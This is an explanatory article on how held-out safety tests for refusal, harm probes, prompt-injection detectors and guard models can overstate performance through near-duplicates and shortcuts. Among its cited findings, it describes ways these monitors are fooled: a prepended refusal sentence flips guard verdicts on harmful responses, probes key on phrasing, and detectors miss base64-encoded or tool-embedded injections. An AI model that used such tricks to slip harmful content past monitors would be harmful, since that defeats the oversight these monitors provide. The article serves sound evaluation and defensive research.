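# Held-out safety evaluations that leak through shared internal representations

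## What a held-out safety test is meant to show, and how it can leak

A held-out safety test measures how an AI model, or a detector that monitors one, handles examples that its developers did not use in training. Developers hold these examples back because a model can do well on its training data by memorizing it, and they want to know how it will handle new requests. Even so, the test examples may share a format, a stock phrase or some other regularity with the training examples, and a model that has learned only that regularity will also score well. The literature has no settled name for the resulting inflation in scores, but *representation leakage* is a convenient one, since the shared regularities are in the model's internal representation of its inputs and need not involve any repeated text.

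In *False Sense of Security*, for example, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the numbers that a large language model computes while it reads a prompt. In one set of runs, the harmful prompts came from the ForbiddenQuestions collection and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The classifiers scored at least 98.8% on a random fifth of the data kept out of training, with all seven language models. The team then tried the same classifiers on HarmBench and AdvBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. Accuracy was 0.5% and 0.4% with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and no higher than 15.2% with any model.

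Those two collections contain only harmful prompts, so the low scores mean that the classifiers labelled nearly all of them harmless. Random guessing would have caught about half. Scores that far below chance suggest a rule that works in the wrong direction, probably one based on grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench, like much of Alpaca, consists of commands. A classifier that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would behave this way.

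### Random tests and shifted tests

Both of these tests count as held-out, but they differ in where the test prompts came from. Developers usually shuffle one dataset and divide it into a training split, which the model learns from, and a test split, which they use to score it. Statisticians call such a test *independent and identically distributed* (IID) because the test items come from the same source by the same process as the training items. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test takes its items from a different source or situation.

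Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy experiment to explain why the first kind of test is not enough. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned position instead of shape, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No IID test can distinguish these rules, because whatever holds in the training pictures also holds in the test pictures.

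Position in that experiment is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but not in general. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines a shortcut as a rule *r* that agrees with the intended rule *f* on every training input and has a shorter description than *f*. Since both rules fit the training data equally well, a learner that favours simple rules will prefer *r*. With real data the agreement is rarely perfect, but a learner can still prefer a shortcut that is right 95% of the time.

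The label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is not very informative unless we know how the test differs from the training data, and by how much. Seth Herd's post *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. Testing it on familiar forks from withheld camera angles is an IID test. A new fork of similar design is barely OOD, and Herd thinks most evaluations of AI models are about that far out. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further out. How far out a test is also depends on the model's earlier training. CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and captions from the web, became known for performing well on drawings and other renditions that seemed unlike its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) traced most of that success to renditions in the training data.

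### What refusal, honesty and harmlessness tests measure

A refusal test measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three language models to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, then tested them on requests from three other collections: AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI. Another language model judged each answer. The harmful response rate averaged 23.5% after standard training and 9.9% after training with the team's new method. A model that refused everything would get a perfect result, so a refusal test also needs a check for wrongful refusals. Kumar and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, and found wrongful refusals at or near zero.

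Honesty is harder to measure, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two by eliciting what a model believes about a proposition, pressuring the model to lie about it, and checking whether the answer under pressure contradicts the belief. It scores accuracy separately, so a model that sincerely believes something false can still count as honest.

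*Harmlessness* is the loosest of these terms, and in practice it covers several kinds of test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results), Anthropic uses the heading "Safeguards and harmlessness" for responses to prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Another Anthropic card lists difficult requests that break the rules, difficult requests that do not, ambiguous contexts, and conversations of several turns. It has a separate chapter on honesty, which includes factual questions and false premises. Each of these tests uses a sample of requests, but a reader wants to draw conclusions about requests outside that sample.

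### Activations, directions, probes and features

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (a word or piece of a word). These activations are the model's *internal representation* of the input at that layer. A *direction* is a line in the space of possible activations along which some property varies. For example, harmless prompts may lie towards one end and harmful ones towards the other.

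A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations, like those in the opening case. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations by a list of learned weights, averages the results over the prompt and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. The learned weights are a direction in activation space. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Much of the appeal of probes is that they add almost no computation, because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway.

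A direction can separate the classes without our knowing what it stands for. *Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are one attempt to find out. An SAE rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each entry, or *feature*, ideally stands for one concept that a person can identify from the texts that make it nonzero. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses an SAE with 131,072 features on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

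### Three levels of overlap

Training and test data can overlap in their wording, in their content, or in the structure that a model's representation gives them.

Identical text is the easiest overlap to find, though developers still miss it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, sitting there verbatim. (The Olmo team has since fixed the error.)

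A *semantic duplicate*, a training item that poses the same problem as a test item in different words, is harder to filter out than an exact copy. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. Standard filters look for long runs of matching characters or words, and semantic duplicates contain few. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

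The third level is shared structure in the representation. Models tend to place inputs with similar properties close together, and the shared property may be a topic, a layout, a tone or the habits of whoever wrote the dataset. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, show that human categories are a poor guide to which inputs a model places together. They built more than 700 tests in which a model had to predict properties of materials from a group it had never seen, such as every compound containing a particular element. Models performed well on most of the tests. In the models' representations, most of the "new" materials lay in regions that the training data already covered well. For example, a training set that excludes all cubic crystals still includes crystals that are only slightly distorted from cubic.

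Removing the first two kinds of overlap may not remove this one. Even good duplicate filters compare one training item with one test item at a time. Shared structure is a relationship between a feature and the right answers across a whole dataset, and it remains however many matching pairs are deleted. An experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues fits this account. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark for which they had found no duplicates in the original training data. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half they had not duplicated.

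Olmo 3's score did not rise on a related benchmark, although that comparison is weak because the model was close to guessing there from the start. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR items by a standard measure had almost no effect, so a shared topic does not explain the gain. Something particular to MuSR items probably does, but the team measured only scores and did not look inside the model, so the exact cause remains unknown. These are also reasoning tests, and the effect may not be the same size on safety tests.

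### A cue that repeats no example

Suppose harmful and benign prompts are equally common, and some cue, perhaps a stock opening phrase, appears in 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the benign ones, in both the training and test data. A detector that checks only for the cue will flag 950 of 1,000 harmful test prompts and 50 of 1,000 benign ones, so it classifies 1,900 of 2,000 correctly and scores 95%.

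Real users' prompts are less uniform. Suppose that in deployment the cue appears in 30% of harmful prompts and still in 5% of benign ones. The rule now catches 300 of 1,000 harmful prompts, so its recall (the share of harmful prompts it catches) falls from 95% to 30%. It still correctly passes 950 of 1,000 benign prompts, so its accuracy is 1,250 out of 2,000, or 62.5%. The test score was 32.5 points too high, even though the test shared no examples with the training data, verbatim or paraphrased.

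In general, if *p* is the share of harmful prompts that have the cue and *q* is the share of benign prompts that have it, the rule's accuracy on balanced classes is (*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2. For a yes-or-no rule, the same formula gives the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting ten times as many prompts in the same way would only increase confidence in the 95% figure.

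The failure shows up in the accuracy here because the classes are balanced. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the rule's accuracy would drop from 95% in testing to 94.35% in deployment, which looks like noise, even though the rule would let through seven in ten harmful prompts.

### When the shared feature is the right one

If the feature in the example were the purpose of the request, namely that the writer wants help to hurt someone, instead of a stock phrase, the test score would still be 95%. A probe could find a direction for it just as easily, and the training and test prompts would overlap along that direction just as much. But this feature would continue to mark harmful prompts in deployment, because it is what makes them harmful. The model would have learned the intended concept, whereas with the stock phrase it learned a shortcut that inflated its score. Neither the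 test score nor the amount of overlap can therefore distinguish generalization, where the training and test prompts share the intended concept, from leakage, where they share a shortcut.

Somebody has to decide what the intended concept is. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations. A detector that reacts to the names of weapons has the right concept if the filter is meant to keep a children's service off the subject of weapons. If the filter is meant to catch people planning violence, the detector is relying on a shortcut, and it will flag historians who write about weapons and miss attackers who avoid naming them.

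Once the intended concept is fixed, a test can forecast deployment only if it breaks the shortcuts that deployment will break. In the invented example, a test in which 30% of harmful prompts carried the cue would have given the correct score of 62.5%. If 95% still carried it, the test would have given 95% again, even if all its topics were new. A test can also break a shortcut more often than deployment will. If no harmful prompt carried the cue, the rule would score 47.5%, which is 15 points too low. Something similar may apply to the deliberately hard splits that Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, make by clustering a model's representations.

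Many established OOD tests seem to fail the condition. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a shift in the data can reveal reliance on shortcuts. Under such a shift, models with better IID scores should not reliably have better OOD scores. On most leading benchmarks they do, which suggests that the shortcuts still work there.

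Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes in the X-rays. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so a detector would be useful only for patients who don't have a tube yet. A test set full of treated patients would never expose the model's reliance on the tubes.

A test taken from another source can still fail to reveal reliance on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models by how heavily they relied on five known shortcuts, then checked which datasets produced a similar ranking. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the ordinary IID test, but only 0.25 and 0.09 for two popular out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts.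 Models trained on most of the OOD datasets relied on the same ones, sometimes about five times as heavily.

Averaging over a whole test set can hide the problem further. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of out-of-distribution test sets, sometimes more than half the set, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse.

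Kumar and colleagues took more trouble than most to show that their refusal tests were out of distribution. Kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts, and a classifier could tell test prompts from training prompts with an AUC of at least 0.964. These checks show that the prompts differ, but not that they differ in the features a model might misuse. If both sets phrased harmful requests bluntly, a model could rely on that phrasing to decide when to refuse, and none of these checks would detect it. The XSTest result is better evidence on this point because it rules out the crudest shortcut, which is to refuse any prompt containing an alarming word.

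*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses a weaker design. It tests harm probes on HarmBench requests against school mathematics problems, so a probe that only detected arithmetic would also score very well.

By contrast, Kramár and colleagues chose distribution shifts that a deployed system would encounter. Among other changes, they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, with no prompt in both sets. Existing types of probe performed poorly. This can happen when a probe averages over tokens, because fifty incriminating tokens in a prompt of ten thousand make up only half a percent of the mean.

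There is a serious argument that suspicion of shared structure is misplaced, because generalization consists of using it. A learner can handle a new case only through what that case has in common with earlier ones. Li and colleagues also provide evidence for this view. Their models could predict the behaviour of compounds of an unseen element when the input described each element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. If the input gives each element only an arbitrary label, generalizing to a new element is impossible in principle. On this view, the unseen element fell inside the region covered by training because the representation was good, and it makes no sense to call that leakage.

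The same argument applies to harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models produce different types of harmful answers through a common mechanism. The paper selects parameters to remove using harmful requests from one category, then tests on another, with a manual check that neither set contains examples of the other's category. If harm is something like a single thing inside a model, training on weapons should improve its handling of fraud, and no learner could pass a test that shared no structure with its training.

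Overlap in internal representations does not seem enough, by itself, to show whether a held-out test leaks. Fomin found that the directions that identify a prompt's source dataset partly overlap with those relevant to safety, and that the AUC of prompt-attack detectors fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Because a safety concept and a shortcut can lie along nearly the same direction, telling them apart requires changing one while keeping the other fixed and checking which one the model relies on.

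Wang and colleagues tested their probes by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts to remove the harm while keeping the form, such as turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites as malicious. When the team rephrased the same harmless content in another style, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The shared feature these probes relied on was therefore largely phrasing. Their harmless training prompts came from general instruction collections, which probably contained few sentences structured like the harmful ones. The experiment shows what the probes learned from that data, but leaves open whether the language model's activations also contain a usable concept of harm that probes could have learned from better data.

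## Repeated requests and shared cues in safety datasets

Wang's probes learned phrasing because phrasing predicted harm in their training data. Such regularities are common in safety datasets because one small team or one set of templates often produces all the entries, and any split of such a dataset puts the same regularities in both the training and held-out sets. Some are near-copies of whole requests, which a search for matching text can find, but others are labelling habits that leave no matching text.

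### Near-identical requests

AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, and many of them repeat one another. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured this repetition by converting each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and computing the cosine similarity of every pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the requests had at least one near-identical partner, and at 0.99, over 11% did.

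HarmBench is less repetitive than AdvBench. At a looser threshold of 0.85, 16% of HarmBench requests were similar to at least one other, against 3.5% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. At the same threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, against nearly 94% of a matched GSM8K sample. This comparison probably overstates the difference slightly, because GSM8K problems are short stories with varied names and objects, while AdvBench consists of brief commands, and commands that open with the same words tend to get similar embeddings whatever they ask for. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that reduces this effect. They also found that the requests in both safety datasets rely heavily on "triggering cues", words and phrases with overtly harmful connotations, and that models' refusals depend largely on these cues.

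A random split puts the near-copies in both training and test data. Suppose a developer trains on 80% of AdvBench and tests on the rest. A test request with one near-identical partner has an 80% chance of that partner being in the training set, and with two partners the chance that at least one is there rises to 96%. Since 45% of requests have partners, on average at least 36% of the test set will have a near-copy in training. At the 0.85 threshold, the figure is at least 71%.

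Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies, using a similarity threshold of 0.9. This cut AdvBench from 520 requests to 207 but removed none of HarmBench's 200. Switching to another benchmark doesn't always avoid repeated requests, because some benchmarks include requests from others. For example, 25 of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT come directly from AdvBench.

Near-copies also make a score look more precise than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has a set of 200 harm-related questions that amount to 162 distinct ones. An error margin based on 200 independent questions is therefore too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or about 1.11. For AdvBench, which has 520 requests and 207 distinct ones, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.6.

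The obvious remedy is to keep each group of near-copies on the same side of the split. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) does this with rewrites, near-duplicates and pairs of prompts that differ in one small detail. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) does it with every paraphrase and disguised version of a source prompt. By contrast, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) separates its training and test prompts by ID number and discloses that it did not check for near-duplicates in meaning.

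### When new wording is not enough

Besides near-copies, shared templates and documents can also raise the score on a random split. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built a dataset of 5,441 prompts for training detectors of *prompt injection*, an attack that slips instructions into text that an AI model will read. Most of the prompts combine one of 12 task templates with one of 48 short documents. A classifier scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool held out for testing, and 70.1% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. It scored 75.5% on a second test with new documents, new attack wording and three attack types absent from training, where a rule that flags everything would have scored 66.0%.

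Most of the gap came from an unfamiliar type of attack rather than from the near-copies. On the second test, the classifier caught only 18.2% of the attacks disguised with encodings such as base64, a type it had never seen. It still caught every attack of two familiar types, even though the documents and the wording were new. Filtering out near-copies from the random split would therefore probably have left its score close to 100%.

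Akhi then added 24 examples of two missing attack types to the training data, and performance on the test examples reserved for this comparison rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The classifier may have learned only that encoded text is malicious, rather than how to recognize the new attacks, because none of the dataset's benign categories consists of encoded text. Running it on a harmless message in base64 would show which it had learned.

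### Duplicates in meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one pair, both programs flatten a nested list, but the first keeps a stack of lists still to process and the second calls itself on each inner list.

To find duplicates of benchmark items, the team embedded about 260 GB of Olmo 3's training text, retrieved the closest matches to each item, and used another language model to judge which matches were real duplicates. They checked this judge against their own labels for 190 pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed up to 30.4% of the true duplicates in one category. The high duplication rates they reported are therefore more likely to be underestimates than overestimates.

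To test whether duplicates raise scores, the team split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark as a control. If the model only memorized answers, only the duplicated half should improve. If it became better at reasoning or coding in general, the control should improve too. The team calls gains on both halves without a gain on the control *shallow generalization*.

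The table gives percent accuracy on MuSR (multistep reasoning puzzles) and MBPP (short Python problems). The controls are True Detective (detective puzzles) and HumanEval (another programming benchmark).

| Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no further training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
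| MuSR: similar items, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| MBPP: no further training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP: similar items, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, even exact copies helped the other half as much as the half they copied, so memorization contributed almost nothing. On MBPP, exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the copied problems and only 2.4 on the others. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the two halves by 8.7 and 7.2 points. They also raised HumanEval by almost 12, so that gain was not shallow by the team's definition. The model may have become better at short Python problems.

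The third benchmark, ZebraLogic, is harder to interpret because about half of its test items were already in Olmo 3's training data. Exact copies raised scores on the copied half by 11.5 points and on the other half by 6.5. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered scores on both halves by more than 8 points.

Training on similar items that were not duplicates produced no real gain on any benchmark, and it lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic from 36.9% to 22.9%. This is the evidence against a shared topic as the explanation, but it is weaker for MuSR because the corpus contained no puzzles like MuSR's, and the closest items reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Nobody tested puzzles with MuSR's format and a different underlying logic. If those also raised scores, the cause would be familiarity with the style of puzzle, and duplicates would help only because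 they share that style. The worked solutions used for training may also have contributed to the gains. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, and a better teacher model produced larger gains.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Training only on duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how common duplicates are in practice. For MBPP, about 40% of the training items in the top 0.1% by similarity were true duplicates. Multiplying 40% by 0.1% gives 0.04%, or about 4 duplicates of any given test item per 10,000 training items. The team then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of the 125 puzzles in one half.

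After ten passes through this data, the models did better on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. The Olmo 3 result is the least reliable of these, because there was no difference after five passes and part of the later gap came from a fall in the clean model's accuracy, from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The "realistic" duplication rate also needs some qualification, because it comes from MBPP, and MuSR had no natural duplicates in the corpus. Each puzzle had only 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, but together the duplicates made up 5% of the training data. The experiment still shows that a modest proportion of duplicates, mixed with ordinary data, can raise scores on items that were not themselves duplicated.

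The evidence that the gains are limited to the benchmark is weaker. Olmo 3 started only about four points above chance on True Detective. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that has little to do with logic puzzles. Scores on HumanEval, the most closely matched control, changed.

These are all reasoning and coding benchmarks, so the 10 and 20 point gains don't carry over to refusal or honesty tests. A model learning to refuse only needs a rule about when to use a skill it already has, which could make the effect larger or smaller. Training on part of a safety benchmark, or on equivalent material, could still raise the score on the rest.

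Safety researchers often split benchmarks this way. *TAP* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, measures refusal on 144 HarmBench requests after training on 2,851 prompts, including 256 other HarmBench requests. Only two of the 144 test requests had a similarity above 0.90 to any training prompt, and 78.5% had none above 0.65. Even so, the paper acknowledges in an appendix that the result "may still benefit from within-benchmark pattern transfer". Given the MuSR result, this caveat deserves more weight.

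### What text filters miss

GPT-3's developers looked for test items in their training data by searching for 13 consecutive words in common, and GPT-4's developers searched for 50 consecutive characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied both methods to the semantic duplicates they had found. Each method removed about 6% of the duplicates for CodeForces and less than 0.3% of those for MBPP. The method that Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78% for CodeForces and 0.04% for MBPP.

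Copied text also remains a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 96% of HumanEval's test examples and 85% of OpenBookQA's had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. When given a few examples from a benchmark, some models of this kind write out others, including the answers.

Safety test prompts can also overlap with the sources of training text. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, compared models trained on either safety text or ordinary web text late in pretraining, and measured how much of their refusal behaviour remained after later training. Of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, 196 overlapped with the sources of the safety text, including 185 exact matches. Only 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of 200 unsafe XSTest prompts overlapped. With the overlapping prompts removed, the model trained on safety text lost 8.2 points less refusal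 than the other, compared with 9.1 points on the full set. The conclusion that safety text helps preserve refusal therefore still holds, but it depends mostly on XSTest, where the difference was 16.2 points.

Text matching can miss almost all overlap when test items are translated. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) audited the training data of their own *guard model*, a classifier that screens another model's prompts and responses. Their scan found that at least 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections overlapped with the training data, but it found only 0.07% overlap for an English version of the same items. Their filter had also left 21.3% of the test prompts from Aegis-2.0, a moderation dataset, in the training data, even though they had included that dataset in the filter's removal list.

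In the same audit, Oblakov and colleagues deleted 199 exact matches from the Aegis-2.0 test, and the model's F1 (a score that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) barely changed, from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Stricter deletion lowered it to 0.809. On most of their other tests, removing the overlap changed the score by 0.017 or less.

This kind of check can rule out memorization, but it would have missed the effect of contamination on MuSR, where the copied and uncopied halves scored within a point of each other. Deleting the copied half from the test would have lowered the overall score by about 0.3 points, and an auditor would have concluded that the contamination was harmless. Measuring the full effect requires removing the overlapping items from the *training* data and retraining, which takes far more compute. Oblakov and colleagues'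 model caught all but 4 of the 4,417 attacks in the Russian set, and they rightly advise against reading that as an independent estimate of generalization.

Comparing embeddings catches some of what text matching misses, but the threshold is largely a convention. *ToolSafe* (2026) treats a similarity below 0.9 as a sign of no leakage, and *StepGuard* (2026) reports similar figures to argue that near-duplicates are unlikely to explain its results. In the data of Spiesberger and colleagues, 60% to 85% of the pairs above 0.8 were duplicates, so a cut-off of 0.9 could miss many duplicates. But the papers use different embedding models, so their scores may not be comparable.

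Text matching can also flag copies that make no difference. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector whose public training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark that places attacks in the output of an AI agent's tools.

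PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack strings from a third benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose strings were in its training data and 55.8% of the others. The second figure is rough because only nine strings were new, but there is no sign that training on the exact words helped. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. The best detector on the two agent benchmarks fits this conclusion, since its developers trained it on agent-style inputs that shared no data with any of the benchmarks.

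### Shortcuts that several datasets have in common

A developer who tests on a separate dataset avoids repeated items but may still meet the same shortcuts. In their question-answering study, Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance on shortcuts directly. The models had to find the answer to a question within a passage. One shortcut is to pick a phrase close to words from the question, and another is to pick the only name of the right type. For each of five shortcuts, the team split the ordinary test set of the SQuAD dataset into questions the shortcut could solve and questions it could not. A larger drop in accuracy from the first group to the second meant that the model relied more on the shortcut.

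The rank correlation of 0.70 between this measure and the ordinary test means that the two rankings put about 85% of model pairs in the same order. For Natural Questions, the worst of the five OOD datasets, the figure is about 55%, barely better than chance. Three of the five did somewhat better than the ordinary test, so separate datasets can be informative. But choosing the top model on Natural Questions or NewsQA could result in one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best available model.

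Models trained on some of the out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets relied on the same shortcuts much more than a model trained on SQuAD. When a shortcut stopped working, the SQuAD model lost about 3% of its accuracy on average, while models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost 15% to 16%. High scores on these datasets can therefore come partly from the reliance on shortcuts that an OOD test is supposed to expose.

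TriviaQA was also the best of the five datasets at revealing which models relied on shortcuts. A dataset that leads models to learn shortcuts can apparently still be a good test for them, and the team found no clear relation between how much a dataset encourages shortcuts and how well it reveals them. They suspect that SearchQA and Natural Questions were poor tests because of their unusual formatting, since a model's score on them depends heavily on how well it handles the format. The study covers one task and five shortcuts that researchers already knew about, so it cannot show how often safety tests have the same problem. In safety data, even a prompt's source dataset can act as a cue. Copied attacks don't explain this, since Fomin found no malicious prompt that appeared in two datasets.

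### Refusals that always count as safe

Many guard models read a prompt together with a model's response and judge whether the response is harmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets used to train such guards. One, WildGuardMix, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all of which are labeled "unharmful". In the other, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

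The pattern probably arises because developers often collect safe responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it. Even if every label is correct, a guard model trained on these responses learns to treat an apology as a sign of safety, although a response can apologize and still provide the harmful content.

To test whether guards had learned this rule, Feng and colleagues put a refusal sentence, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", in front of each of 282 harmful responses. They tried three refusal sentences and counted how often at least one changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three other sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris." For WildGuard-7B, which its developers trained on WildGuardMix, the refusal sentences changed the verdict on 37.72% of the responses,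 and the control sentences on 0.71%. The guard had labeled only 67.38% of the original responses harmful, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

The effect grew as the sentence became a more complete refusal. "I cannot" alone changed 4.63% of the verdicts, the full sentence changed 21.35%, and the fragment "fulfill your request" changed none. The guard was therefore responding to the meaning of the refusal and not to a keyword, as one would expect if the shortcut lay in its internal representation.

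Two guards trained on data derived from Aegis2 were much less affected. Refusal sentences changed 5.57% and 4.93% of their verdicts, close to the 5.28% and 3.55% for the control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses that go beyond plain refusals, for example by explaining the danger or steering the conversation elsewhere. The guards also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra data made them less affected. Several guards with undisclosed training data also relied on the shortcut.

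Choosing a guard by its F1 score on the unmodified responses would have favoured guards that a single polite sentence could mislead. These responses come from the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix. WildGuard-7B scored 75.85% on them and two guards trained on GR-Train scored 78.42% and 79.33%, while the two Aegis2 guards scored 74.03% and 73.35%.

Some of these guards must also report whether the response was a refusal. A feature that recognizes refusals is the intended concept for that task but a shortcut for judging harm. Feng and colleagues tried to separate the two uses by suppressing a small set of internal components in seven guards. The average share of verdicts that a refusal sentence could change fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, while the F1 for recognizing real refusals changed by no more than 2.11%. The team had selected the components using refusal sentences at the start of a response,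 but the suppression also worked when the sentence came in the middle or at the end.

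## Detectors of harmful prompts when a whole dataset is held out

Feng and colleagues found the refusal shortcut by testing for it directly, which works only for shortcuts that somebody already suspects. Holding out a whole dataset is a more general check, because a detector trained without that dataset can learn its templates, formatting or labelling habits only where other datasets share them. Fomin applied this check, called *leave-one-dataset-out* (LODO) testing, to probes that detect malicious prompts, leaving out each dataset in turn and comparing the results with an ordinary test of the same probes. LODO adapts an established method from other areas of machine learning.

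### Two tests of the same probe

Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, attempts to extract a secret password, jailbreaks (prompts that use role-play or other tricks to get around a model's safety training), and prompt injections hidden in emails, tables, code and tool outputs. The benign ones include ordinary instructions and emails from Enron.

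For each prompt, Fomin recorded the 4,096 activations in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the token that ends the user's message. The probe is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a score between 0 and 1. By default, it classifies a prompt as malicious if the score is above 0.5.

The ordinary test was five-fold cross-validation. Fomin shuffled all the prompts together, split them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The training set never included the test prompts, but it did include other prompts from the same datasets. For LODO, Fomin trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one, repeating this for every dataset. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets because they share a system prompt, which left 17 rounds.

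The AUC over all test prompts was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. In other words, the chance that a random benign prompt outranks a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models:

| Model | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
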